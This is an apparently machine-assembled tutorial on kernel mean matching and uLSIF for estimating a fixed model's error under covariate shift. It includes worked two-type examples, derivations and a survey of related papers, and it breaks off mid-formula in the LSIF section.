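# Kernel Mean Matching and Least-Squares Importance Fitting (uLSIF) for Estimating a Deployed Model's Error

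## Estimating a deployed model's error from labelled data drawn elsewhere

Kernel mean matching (KMM) and unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) estimate a density ratio, which is how much more common an input is in one dataset than in another. Both need only a sample from each dataset. Machine learning researchers devised them in the 2000s to train a model on one mix of inputs and use it on another. The ratio also helps estimate how often a trained model errs in a setting where nobody has yet checked its answers.

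Once a model is in use, the correct labels often arrive late or not at all. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer reports it or a chargeback arrives, and a lender waits months to find out who defaults. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers who lack labels and so monitor how far the inputs have drifted, although drift is only weakly related to the actual loss of performance.

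### The task and a small example

Someone has finished training a model and will not change it. For $n_s$ examples, the source data, the true labels are on hand, so anyone can compute the model's loss on each one. The loss is a score for how wrong an answer is, in the simplest case 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. From deployment come $n_t$ further inputs without labels, the target data. The aim is to find the target error, meaning the model's average loss over the distribution that the target data came from. (Many papers call the source data "training" data and the target data "test" data. Here nobody trains the model on either.)

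Suppose the inputs come in two types, A and B. The model errs on 5% of type A and on 30% of type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the source (100 labelled examples) | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the target (100 unlabelled inputs) | 50% | 50% |
| Model's error rate | 5% | 30% |
| Target share divided by source share | 0.625 | 2.5 |

The model's error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% on the source and 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5% on the target. Its error rate on each type is the same in both places, so the difference comes entirely from the change in mix. Reporting the 10% would understate the deployed error by about 43%.

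### The reweighting identity

The last row of the table gives the correction. Each type-A example in the source should count as less than one example, because type A is rarer in deployment, and each type-B example should count as 2.5 examples.

In general, write $p_s(x)$ and $p_t(x)$ for the source and target densities of an input $x$, and $w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ for the density ratio. Write $\ell(x,y)$ for the model's loss on input $x$ with true label $y$, and $r(x)$ for its average loss on $x$ over the labels that $x$ may carry. Then

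$$
\text{target error} = \int r(x)\,p_t(x)\,dx = \int r(x)\,\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,p_s(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_s\big[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)\big].
$$

The first equality is the definition of the target error. The second multiplies and divides by $p_s(x)$. The resulting integral is an average over the source distribution, from which the labelled examples are drawn, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ denotes that average. In the example it equals the target error, 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 2.5% + 15% = 17.5%.

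The first of the derivation's two assumptions is covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs may change but the distribution of labels given an input may not. Without it, the $r(x)$ estimated from the source labels could differ from the $r(x)$ in deployment. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues), which introduced KMM, illustrates both kinds of shift with breast-cancer screening. The women who attend differ in age from the general population, which is a shift in the inputs. Many of them have also been screened recently and so have a lower risk. This is a shift in the labels given the inputs, and weighting by age cannot correct it.

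The other assumption is that any input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Wherever $p_t(x)$ is above zero, $p_s(x)$ must be too, or the ratio $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ is undefined. *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009), which introduced uLSIF, makes the slightly stronger assumption that the source density is positive everywhere. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) points out that if the two distributions do not overlap at all, even knowing both densities exactly does not help, because the labels give no information about the region where the model now works.

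### The plain and the self-normalised estimate

With a finite sample, the source average becomes a sum. The plain estimate multiplies each source loss by its weight and divides by the number of examples:

$$
\hat{R}_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s} w(x_i)\,\ell(x_i,y_i).
$$

Lu, Zhang and colleagues note in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) that, for a fixed model and the true weights, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value over source samples equals the target error.

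The estimate from any single sample can differ from 17.5%. Suppose the 100 labelled examples contain 84 of type A, with 4 errors, and 16 of type B, with 5 errors. The unweighted error rate is 9%, and the plain estimate is (4 × 0.625 + 5 × 2.5)/100 = 15%. Part of the shortfall from 17.5% comes from the mix of examples in the sample, not from the model. The true weights average 1 over the source distribution, but in this sample they sum to 84 × 0.625 + 16 × 2.5 = 92.5 instead of 100. If the model had erred on every input, the plain estimate would therefore have been 92.5%. With 25 examples of type B among the 100, it would have been above 100%.

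The self-normalised estimate removes this oddity by dividing by the sum of the weights:

$$
\hat{R}_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_{i} w(x_i)\,\ell(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{i} w(x_i)}.
$$

In the same sample, the self-normalised estimate is 15/92.5 = 16.2%, and for a model that always errs it is 100% whatever the sample. The estimate is a ratio of two weighted averages (Li, 2025, course notes *Statistical Simulation*), so any constant factor in the weights cancels and the weights need to be correct only up to scale.

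The price is a small bias. *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), a paper on quantum computing that uses the same estimator, derives an approximation to it which in the present notation reads

$$
\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{n_s}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[w(x)^2\,(R - \ell(x,y))\big],
$$

where $R$ is the target error. For the two-type example the expectation is about −0.117, so with 100 source examples the self-normalised estimate is too low by roughly 0.12 percentage points on average, and with 1,000 by about a tenth of that. Against a target error of 17.5% this hardly matters. The variance of the estimate, which a later section works out, is much the larger concern.

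### From weighted training to weighted evaluation

Statisticians have long weighted samples to represent a different population, both in surveys and in simulation, where this is called importance sampling. Shimodaira (2000) introduced the term covariate shift and first used such weights to correct for it when training a model. Shimodaira showed that if a model family is too simple to contain the true relationship, a fit to unweighted source data does not converge to the best model for the target, however much data there is. A fit with each loss multiplied by $w(x)$ does, but it can be unstable, so Shimodaira proposed raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 as a compromise.

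That compromise required a way to choose the power. The usual method for such choices is cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the labelled data, trains on the rest and measures the error on the held-out part. Under covariate shift, the held-out part has the source's mix of inputs, so its error estimates the source error instead of the target error. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) proposed multiplying each held-out loss by its weight. Using the identity above, they proved that holding out one example at a time then gives an unbiased estimate of the target error of a model trained on one example fewer. Earlier corrections for the shift had worked only for particular losses and models. This proof holds for any loss and model, including the 0/1 loss of ordinary classification.

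In one of their simulations, a straight-line model had to fit a curve from 150 noisy points centred on 1, then predict around 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, choosing the power by ordinary cross-validation gave a mean squared error of 0.356 on the target. Weighted cross-validation gave 0.077, close to the 0.069 that the best choice in each repetition would have given. In a two-dimensional classification task, the misclassification rate was 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation and 10.8% with weighted, against a best possible 9.0%. The gain on real data was smaller. Across 14 sets of brain recordings from people using a brain-computer interface, weighted cross-validation led to a better classifier than ordinary cross-validation in 3 and a worse one in none.

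However flexible a fixed model is, if it errs more on type B than on type A, it will have a higher error where type B is more common. Estimating its error is therefore not subject to a common objection to weighting in training, which is that a flexible enough model fits the true relationship everywhere, so the mix of inputs ceases to matter. Even for training, *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* points out that one must still choose how flexible the model should be, and that the cross-validation score used to choose is biased under the shift.

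Estimating a fixed model's error is the simplest case of weighted cross-validation because it requires no retraining. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022) set up this problem in *MANDOLINE*, with a fixed model, a labelled source set and an unlabelled target set. The proof by Sugiyama and colleagues assumes the true ratio $w(x)$ is known, but in practice it isn't.

### Why the ratio rather than two densities

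In the two-type example, we can estimate each type's weight by counting, then dividing its share of the target sample by its share of the source sample. This works because there are only two types and each occurs many times. Real inputs are sentences, images or long rows of numbers, and hardly any value occurs twice. We then need density estimation, which fits a smooth function to how densely the data lie around each point. The obvious method is to fit one density to the source inputs and another to the target inputs, then divide the second by the first.

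Huang and colleagues raise two objections to estimating both densities and dividing one by the other. First, small errors in the estimated source density, which is the denominator, can cause large errors in the weights. If the true source density at some input is 0.010 and the estimate is 0.002, the weight is five times too large. An error of the same size where the source density is 0.400 changes the weight by about 2%. The damage is therefore greatest where source examples are scarce, which is also where true weights tend to be large and a single example's loss already has a large effect on the estimate. Second, estimating two full densities is more than the task requires, since the estimate of the target error uses only the ratio at the source examples. Kanamori and colleagues add that density estimation is hard in many dimensions without a simple and accurate formula for the shape of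 the distribution.

The case against estimating the two densities separately is weak in few dimensions. When Sugiyama and colleagues replaced the true densities in their simulations with separately estimated ones, the results barely changed, but those inputs had only one or two dimensions. Adil and Błasiok prove that separate estimation can succeed for any pair of distributions from a family that can be learned efficiently from samples, such as Gaussians. Their version discards every source example whose estimated ratio exceeds a bound $B$. It requires that the true ratio seldom comes near $B$ on target inputs, and that the source density is learned about $B$ times more accurately than the target density. The theorem also needs a known, learnable family, and no one can name one for the inputs of most deployed models. KMM and uLSIF don't need such a family, because they estimate the ratio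 without estimating either density.

Classifier-based weighting is a common alternative to kernel mean matching and uLSIF. It trains a probabilistic classifier, often logistic regression, to distinguish target inputs from source inputs. If $q(x)$ is the classifier's probability that $x$ belongs to the target, the weight is $\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}$, where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of source and target inputs. Kanamori and colleagues see a practical advantage in being able to tune the classifier with ordinary cross-validation, since separating two samples is a standard supervised task.

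### Kernels and the kernel mean

KMM and uLSIF both compare inputs through a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are. The most common is the Gaussian kernel,

$$
k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),
$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. Two identical inputs score 1, two inputs one width apart score 0.61, and two inputs three widths apart score 0.01, which for most purposes is nothing.

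If a kernel $k$ is symmetric and positive definite (no weighted sum of the form $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j k(x_i,x_j)$ is negative), each input can be mapped to a feature vector so that the kernel of two inputs equals the inner product of their feature vectors. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the kernel $\langle x,x'\rangle^2$ on two-number inputs, whose features are $(x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2)$. The inner product of the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 5, so their kernel is 25, and the inner product of their feature vectors is also 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. Computing the kernel directly takes less work, and for the Gaussian kernel it is the only practical option because the feature vectors have infinitely many entries.

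These vectors belong to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), whose members are functions. The space represents an input $x$ by the function $k(x,\cdot)$, which gives the similarity of $x$ to every input. It also contains weighted sums of such functions and their limits. The space is called "reproducing" because the inner product of any function $f$ in it with $k(x,\cdot)$ is $f(x)$. In the two-type example, let the kernel be 1 for two inputs of the same type and 0 otherwise. Type A then has the feature vector (1, 0), type B has (0, 1), and the model's error rates form the function $r$ = (0.05, 0.30). The inner product of $r$ with (0, 1) is 0.30, the error rate on type B.

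The kernel mean of a sample is the average of its feature vectors, $\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x_i,\cdot)$. How much information it keeps about the distribution depends on the kernel. If the inputs are numbers and the kernel is their product, the kernel mean is equivalent to the ordinary mean, so a narrow and a wide distribution with the same mean have the same kernel mean. The kernel $(xx'+1)^2$ also captures the second moment, which distinguishes the two. With a Gaussian kernel, two distributions have the same kernel mean only if they are identical. Kernels with this property are called characteristic.

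The reproducing property extends from single inputs to distributions, so the average of any function $f$ in the RKHS over a distribution is the inner product of $f$ with the distribution's kernel mean. For the two types, the source's kernel mean is (0.8, 0.2) and the target's is (0.5, 0.5). The inner product of $r$ with the source's kernel mean is the source error, 0.10, and its inner product with the target's is the target error, 0.175. Multiplying the type-A feature vectors in the source by 0.625 and the type-B ones by 2.5 moves the source's kernel mean to (0.5, 0.5), the same as the target's.

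## How kernel mean matching computes weights

The weights of 0.625 and 2.5 in the two-type example came from the shares in the table. Kernel mean matching instead searches for weights that bring the two kernel means together and uses them as estimates of the density ratio.

### The problem when both distributions are known

Suppose for now that we know both distributions exactly. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the feature vector $k(x,\cdot)$ and $\mu_t$ for the target's kernel mean. Huang and colleagues look for a weight function $\beta(x)$ that solves

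$$
\min_{\beta}\ \Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\beta(x)\,\varphi(x)\big]-\mu_t \Big\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta(x)\ge 0,\quad \mathbb{E}_s[\beta(x)]=1.
$$

The expectation inside the norm is the source's kernel mean after reweighting. The two constraints make $\beta(x)\,p_s(x)$ a probability density, so it is never negative and integrates to 1. The true ratio $w(x)$ meets both constraints and brings the distance to zero, because weighting the source by $w(x)$ turns it into the target. It is therefore always a solution, but with a poor choice of kernel it is not the only one.

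For example, a source might contain the inputs −1, 0 and 1 in equal proportions, while every target input is 0. Both distributions have a mean of 0, so their kernel means are equal under the kernel $xx'$. Setting every weight to 1 therefore gives a distance of zero, although the true weights are 0, 3 and 0. If the model errs on 30% of the inputs at −1 and at 1, and never at 0, weights of 1 give an estimated target error of 20%, when the true error is zero.

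If a kernel is universal, different distributions always have different kernel means. A kernel with this property is called characteristic. On a closed and bounded set of inputs, a kernel is universal if its RKHS contains a function as close as we like, at every input, to any given continuous function. The Gaussian kernel is universal. Huang and colleagues prove that universal kernels are characteristic in the technical report that accompanies their paper, roughly as follows. If two distributions differ, some continuous function $g$ has a different average under each, with a gap of $D$ between the averages. Because the kernel is universal, its RKHS contains a function $f$ that is within $D/4$ of $g$ at every input. Replacing $g$ by $f$ moves each average by at most $D/4$, so the two averages of $f$ still differ by at least $D/2$. Each average is the inner product of $f$ with a kernel mean,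 so the kernel means must differ too.

If the reweighted source has the same kernel mean as the target, the two distributions are the same, so $\beta(x)\,p_s(x)=p_t(x)$ and $\beta(x)$ is the density ratio $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ wherever $p_s(x)>0$.

Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, consider how to rank several trained classifiers by target error with labels only for the source. They average each classifier's loss, as in the previous section. If the expected loss $r(x)$ belongs to the RKHS, as it did for the two types, any weights that match the kernel means give the right average, even if they are far from the density ratio. Yu and Szepesvári call this condition nearly impossible to meet exactly, and without it the estimate can converge much more slowly, as a later section explains.

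### From two samples to a quadratic program

In practice we have only samples, $x_1,\dots,x_{n_s}$ from the source and $x'_1,\dots,x'_{n_t}$ from the target. Averages replace the expectations, and the unknown function $\beta(x)$ becomes a list of $n_s$ numbers, one weight $\beta_i$ for each source example. The squared distance to minimise is

$$
\Big\lVert \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i}\beta_i\,\varphi(x_i)-\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j}\varphi(x'_j)\Big\rVert^2 .
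$$

For any two vectors, $\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\langle a,a\rangle-2\langle a,b\rangle+\langle b,b\rangle$. Each inner product here is a kernel value, so the feature vectors themselves drop out. Cheng and You (2020), in *Adaptive Matching of Kernel Means*, write out the result:

$$
\frac{1}{n_s^2}\sum_{i,j}\beta_i\beta_j\,k(x_i,x_j)\;-\;\frac{2}{n_s n_t}\sum_{i,j}\beta_i\,k(x_i,x'_j)\;+\;\frac{1}{n_t^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x'_i,x'_j).
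$$

The last term contains no weights, so it has no influence on which weights are best. To tidy up the other two terms, let $K$ be the $n_s\times n_s$ matrix of similarities between source examples, and let $\kappa$ be a list of $n_s$ numbers that measure how close each source example lies to the target sample:

$$
K_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j),\qquad \kappa_i=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t}k(x_i,x'_j).
$$

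The two remaining terms are then $\frac{1}{n_s^2}\beta^\top K\beta-\frac{2}{n_s^2}\kappa^\top\beta$. Multiplying by $n_s^2/2$ does not change the minimiser, and with two limits on the weights this gives the program that Huang and colleagues solve:

$$
\min_{\beta}\ \tfrac12\,\beta^\top K\beta-\kappa^\top\beta\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\beta_i\le B,\quad \Big|\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_i\beta_i-1\Big|\le\varepsilon .
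$$

This is a quadratic program, meaning it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It is also convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum.

The term $\kappa^\top\beta$ increases the weights, especially for source examples with many target inputs nearby. These examples have a large $\kappa_i$, so raising their weights lowers the objective by a lot. The term $\beta^\top K\beta$ grows when two similar source examples both have large weights. This keeps weights down in crowded parts of the source, where the weight appropriate for a region is divided among its many examples.

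If no limit on the weights gets in the way, the two pulls balance at every source example. Setting the derivative for $\beta_i$ to zero gives

$$
\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_j\beta_j\,k(x_i,x_j)=\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_j k(x_i,x'_j).
$$

With a Gaussian kernel, the right-hand side is a smoothed count of the target inputs around $x_i$, and the left-hand side is the same count for the source inputs, each multiplied by its weight. Kernel mean matching chooses the weights that make the two sides equal at every labelled example.

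### The two-type example

Let the kernel be 1 for two inputs of the same type and 0 otherwise. Suppose the 100 source examples contain 80 of type A, with 4 errors, and 20 of type B, with 6 errors, and the 100 target inputs split 50 to 50. Every source example then has $\kappa_i=50$. The balance condition is $80\,\beta_A=50$ for type A and $20\,\beta_B=50$ for type B, where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the weights for each type. The solutions, $\beta_A=0.625$ and $\beta_B=2.5$, are the true weights, and the estimated error is (4 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5)/100 = 17.5%.

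This solution needs a weight cap $B$ of at least 2.5. (The cap has nothing to do with type B.) With a cap of 2, the result depends on the sum tolerance $\varepsilon$ as well:

| Weight cap $B$ | Sum tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Weight of type A | Weight of type B | Average weight | Plain estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or more | any | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
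| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.0 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 0.1 or more | 0.625 | 2 | 0.9 | 14.5% | 16.1% |

With $\varepsilon=0$ the weights must average exactly 1. The cap keeps type B a tenth short of its full share, so the missing tenth goes to type A, on which the model rarely errs, and the estimate falls to 15.0%. With a tolerance of at least 0.1, type A keeps its correct weight and the missing tenth is not reassigned. The plain estimate treats that tenth as error-free and gives 14.5%. The self-normalised estimate divides by 0.9, which assumes that the missing tenth has the same error rate as the rest, and gives 16.1%. All three estimates are too low because the cap reduces the weight of type B, on which the model errs more. If the model erred more on type A, the $\varepsilon=0$ and self-normalised estimates would be too high instead.

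### Why the sum tolerance depends on the cap

In the earlier sample of 84 type-A and 16 type-B examples, the true weights averaged 0.925 instead of 1, so the program would have excluded them with any tolerance below 0.075.

Huang and colleagues set the tolerance according to how far this average usually falls from 1. Numbers between 0 and $B$ have a standard deviation of at most $B/2$, so by the central limit theorem the average of $n_s$ weights is approximately normal around 1, with a standard deviation of at most $B/(2\sqrt{n_s})$. They therefore recommend a tolerance of order $B/\sqrt{n_s}$. In the example, with $B=2.5$ and 100 examples, the bound on the standard deviation is 0.125, and the actual value is 0.075. The sample with 16 type-B examples was one standard deviation from the expected result, which is common. *Transfer Learning Through Conditional Quantile Matching* (2026) solves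 the same program with a tolerance of the same order. Yu and Szepesvári drop the constraint on the sum to simplify their analysis.

In that sample of 84 type A and 16 type B points, kernel mean matching does not return the true weights even when the constraints allow them. With a target sample that splits 50 to 50, the balance condition gives weights of 50/84 = 0.595 for type A and 50/16 = 3.125 for type B. The sample had 4 errors on type A and 5 on type B, so the estimated error is (4 × 0.595 + 5 × 3.125)/100 = 18.0%. The true weights gave 15% with the plain estimate and 16.2% with the self-normalised one. The fitted weights give a better estimate here because they correct for this sample's mix of types as well as for the shift between the distributions.

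The same property makes the method sensitive to chance variation in the target sample. If 55 of the 100 unlabelled inputs had been type B, the fitted weights would have matched that 55%, and the estimate would have been 18.75% even with the exact 80 to 20 split in the source sample.

### Different weights with almost the same objective

With the type kernel, the program fixes only the total weight on each type, 50 for type A and 50 for type B. It can reach the type-B total by giving all 20 type-B examples a weight of 2.5, or by giving ten of them a weight of 5 and the other ten a weight of 0. In the second case, the estimate is again 17.5% if 3 of the model's 6 type-B errors are among the ten weighted examples, but it is 27.5% if 5 are and 7.5% if 1 is. Because the weights don't depend on the labels, the estimate is still right on average over the choice of ten, but it uses fewer examples.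 Huang and colleagues make the general point in their technical report that if the kernel means match closely and the expected loss belongs to the RKHS, the estimate has little bias whatever the individual weights are, but uneven weights increase its variance.

With a Gaussian kernel and no repeated inputs, the program has exactly one solution, but its objective can be almost flat around that solution, so the computed weights can depend on the solver. Wen, Greiner and Schuurmans (2015), in *Correcting Covariate Shift with the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm*, ran three solvers on the same 128 source and 128 target points. The solvers reached very similar objective values but markedly different weights. They found no criterion in the literature for preferring one set of weights over another.

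A small penalty on the squared weights is one way to choose among weights with the same total, since it favours spreading that total evenly. Cheng and You give the solution with such a penalty, but without the cap or the constraint on the sum, as $\beta=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\kappa$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. In the 80 to 20 example, this gives every type-B example the same weight, $50/(20+\lambda)$. The penalty also shrinks the weights. With $\lambda=1$ they are 0.617 and 2.38, and the estimate is 16.8%. The formula can also give negative weights.

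### Weights at the source examples and nowhere else

The program returns $n_s$ weights and no rule for computing a weight at any other input. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2009), in *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation*, describe this as transduction, which means estimating values at given points instead of learning a function.

Kernel mean matching gives weights only at the labelled examples, which is enough for a single estimate of a fixed model's error. Adding labelled examples requires solving the whole quadratic program again. A bank that adds newly confirmed fraud cases every week has no weights for them until it does this, and the new solution also changes the weights of the older cases.

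Kernel mean matching does not produce weights for held-out data, so you cannot use ordinary cross-validation directly to choose its settings. A later section describes what people do instead.

Some versions of kernel mean matching learn a weight function. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama analyse one that searches the RKHS for this function by minimising the same distance between kernel means plus a penalty. It is closely related to the least-squares method of the next section but harder to solve accurately. *Some notes concerning a generalized KMM-type optimization method for density ratio estimation* (Alecsa, 2023) describes another version, in which a neural network outputs the weight and is trained to reduce the distance between the kernel means on random batches of data. The trained network can compute a weight for any new input.

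### The cost of large samples

The matrix $K$ has $n_s^2$ entries. At eight bytes per entry, it takes 800 megabytes for 10,000 source examples and 80 gigabytes for 100,000. Computing $\kappa$ requires $n_s\times n_t$ kernel evaluations but only $n_s$ running totals in memory. To solve the program, a standard interior-point solver factorises an $n_s\times n_s$ matrix at every step, so doubling the source sample multiplies the computation per step by about eight.

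Wen and colleagues compare two solvers that need less computation. Projected gradient descent moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest, then adjusts them to satisfy the constraints, which takes on the order of $n_s^2$ multiplications per step. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm finds the source example whose feature vector would most reduce the mismatch, shrinks all the current weights by a common factor and gives the freed weight to that example. Each step needs only that example's column of $K$, so the work per step grows in proportion to $n_s$. On nine datasets, with up to 5,000 source and 2,000 target examples, the Frank-Wolfe version took between 1.1 and 1.3 seconds and projected gradient between 1.5 and 3.3, a smaller gain than the difference in work per step might suggest.

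*Ensemble Kernel Mean Matching* (Miao, Farahat and Kamel, 2015) splits the problem into smaller ones by dividing the target sample into parts, estimating a set of weights for each part and combining them in a weighted sum. Alecsa explains that this is valid because the target distribution is a mixture of the parts, so its density ratio is the same mixture of the parts' ratios, with each part weighted in proportion to its size. Miao and colleagues prove a smaller error bound for the ensemble than for the single large problem, and report better accuracy and shorter running times on benchmark data.

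Any difference between solving in parts and solving once must come from the limits on the weights, at least where $K$ is invertible. Without those limits the solution is $K^{-1}\kappa$. Since $\kappa$ is a weighted sum of the vectors computed from each part, the same weighted sum of the parts' solutions gives exactly the weights from solving once. The split leaves the source matrix $K$ as large as before, and Alecsa notes that the ensemble is therefore unsuitable when the source sample is the large one.

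Alecsa describes a method for large source samples that repeatedly draws random subsets, solves a small problem on each and merges the weights. A subset of 1,000 examples needs only an 8-megabyte matrix. Another method, SKMM, combines random source subsets with a partition of the target.

Cheng and You reduce computation by using only some of the target inputs. One of their versions scores each target input by its total similarity to the others and keeps the highest scorers (100 in the experiments). This is risky for estimating error. Suppose the target sample has 60 inputs of type A and 40 of type B. With the type kernel, each type-A input scores 60 and each type-B input scores 40, so the 50 highest scorers are all of type A. Type B would then get zero weight, and the estimated error would be 5% instead of the target error of 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. Cheng and You found this version too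 dependent on the particular data. Their main proposal starts from random draws of target inputs, repeats the selection several times and combines the results.

The original program remains practical for a few thousand source examples. The R package described in CRAN's *Distribution Comparison Through Density Ratio Estimation* has separate functions for kernel mean matching and uLSIF.

### The 2006 experiments

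Huang and colleagues tested their weights by training models with them. They did not test how well the weights estimate the error of a model that is already fixed. In 23 experiments on benchmark data they picked the training examples in a deliberately biased way, then trained a classifier or a regression model without weights, with weights from the true selection probabilities, and with KMM weights. The KMM weights gave the lowest test error in 13 experiments and beat unweighted training in all 23, though sometimes by very little: on a German credit dataset the error was 28.0% against 28.3%. (The technical report says 16 of 23 with the same results. The table has 13 outright wins and 4 ties for first place, so the higher figure probably includes some of the ties.)

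KMM weights also beat the true selection weights in many of these experiments. A possible reason is that fitted weights can correct for an unlucky sample, as in the two-type example, but Huang and colleagues do not test this explanation. They saw no improvement on the smaller datasets and suggest that weighting made the effective sample size too small. In some experiments, selection depended on the labels, which violates covariate shift, but the weights still helped. They set the cap at 1,000 and the tolerance at $(\sqrt{n_s}-1)/\sqrt{n_s}$, which for 100 examples lets the average weight lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1.9, so the constraints barely restricted the weights.

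Later training results are much less favourable. Wen and colleagues trained linear models on nine datasets with an artificial shift. KMM weights lowered the test loss on all four classification datasets, by 3% to 20%, but often raised it on the five regression datasets. On one of these, a simulated robot arm, weights computed with the Frank-Wolfe solver gave 7.7 times the loss of unweighted training, and weights computed with projected gradient gave 3.6 times. Wen and colleagues attribute the poor results to a kernel width that is hard to tune and to the many different sets of weights that fit almost equally well.

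## How uLSIF fits the density ratio

Unlike kernel mean matching, least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) and its unconstrained version, uLSIF, give a weight for any input. They model the density ratio as a function with adjustable coefficients and choose the coefficients by least squares. Least-squares regression normally needs observed values of the quantity it fits, and nobody observes the density ratio, but Kanamori and colleagues found a way to fit it without those values.

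### A sum of bumps centred on target inputs

The model is

$$
\hat w(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{b}\alpha_\ell\,k(x,c_\ell),
$$

where $k$ is the Gaussian kernel with width $\sigma$ and the centres $c_1,\dots,c_b$ are fixed points. Each term is a bump around its centre, and the coefficient $\alpha_\ell$ sets its height. Kanamori and colleagues draw the centres at random from the target sample, usually 100 of them, or use every target input if there are fewer than 100.

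uLSIF centres its bumps on target inputs because a sum of bumps needs many bumps where the function is large and few where it is close to zero. In one published simulation, the source is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. The true ratio is 0.0007 at $x=1$, about 15 at $x=2$ and about 29 at its peak near $x=2.33$. Centres drawn from the target cluster around 2, where the ratio is large. If the centres came from the source, 84% of them would lie below 1.5, where the ratio is under 0.45, and on average fewer than one in 200 would lie beyond the peak.

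In preliminary experiments, Kanamori and colleagues also put bumps on the source inputs as well as the target inputs. This did not improve the fit and took slightly more computation. However, *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) rederives the method and describes the bump centres as typically a random subset of the source sample.

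### How the unknown ratio cancels

To measure how well $\hat w$ fits, take half the squared difference between $\hat w$ and the true ratio $w$, averaged over the source distribution, and expand the square:

$$
\frac12\int(\hat w-w)^2\,p_s\,dx=\frac12\int \hat w^2\,p_s\,dx-\int \hat w\,w\,p_s\,dx+\frac12\int w^2\,p_s\,dx .
$$

The last term does not contain $\hat w$, so it has no influence on which $\hat w$ is best. The middle term contains the unknown $w$, but only in the product $w\,p_s$. Since $w=p_t/p_s$, that product is $p_t$, and the middle term becomes the average of $\hat w$ over the target. What remains to minimise is

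$$
J(\hat w)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\hat w(x)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_t\big[\hat w(x)\big],
$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the target distribution. Both averages are easy to estimate, the first from the source sample and the second from the target sample.

In the two-type example, setting both weights to 1 gives $J=0.5-1=-0.5$, and the true weights of 0.625 and 2.5 give $J=0.78125-1.5625=-0.78125$. The difference of 0.28125 equals half the mean squared error of the weights of 1, ½(0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 1.5²), which confirms the algebra.

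Averaging the squared error over the source makes sense because the estimate of the target error uses the weights only at source examples. Enabe and Provasi show that the plain estimate has a bias of $\mathbb{E}_s[(\hat w-w)\,\ell]$, whose size is at most the root mean square error of the weights times the root mean square loss, both over the source. With all weights set to 1 in the two-type example, the two factors are 0.75 and 0.316, so the bound is 23.7 percentage points. The actual bias is 7.5 points.

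The bound is loose because it allows for the weights being wrong exactly where the model errs. The least-squares fit does not favor accuracy there, since $J$ does not include the losses. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) fits a density ratio by minimizing twice the same objective, which it calls the Riesz risk. The paper points out that a ratio fitted this way approximates the true one as a whole, but in general leaves a mismatch in the single average on which the bias of its final estimate depends. When estimating a fixed model's error, that is the average of the expected loss $r(x)$.

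### From LSIF to uLSIF

Substituting the sum of bumps into $J$ and replacing the two expectations by sample averages gives a quadratic function of the coefficients, $\frac12\alpha^\top\hat H\alpha-\hat h^\top\alpha$, with

$$
\hat H_{\ell\ell'}=\frac1{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}k(x_i,c_\ell)\,k(x_i,c_{\ell'}),\qquad
\hat h_\ell=\frac1{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t}k(x'_j,c_\ell).
$$

The entry $\hat h_\ell$ is large if many target inputs lie near centre $c_\ell$. The entry $\hat H_{\ell\ell'}$ is large if many source inputs lie near both $c_\ell$ and $c_{\ell'}$. The uLSIF objective has the same form as that of kernel mean matching, but with one unknown per bump instead of one per source example.

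LSIF minimises it with a penalty and a constraint:

$$
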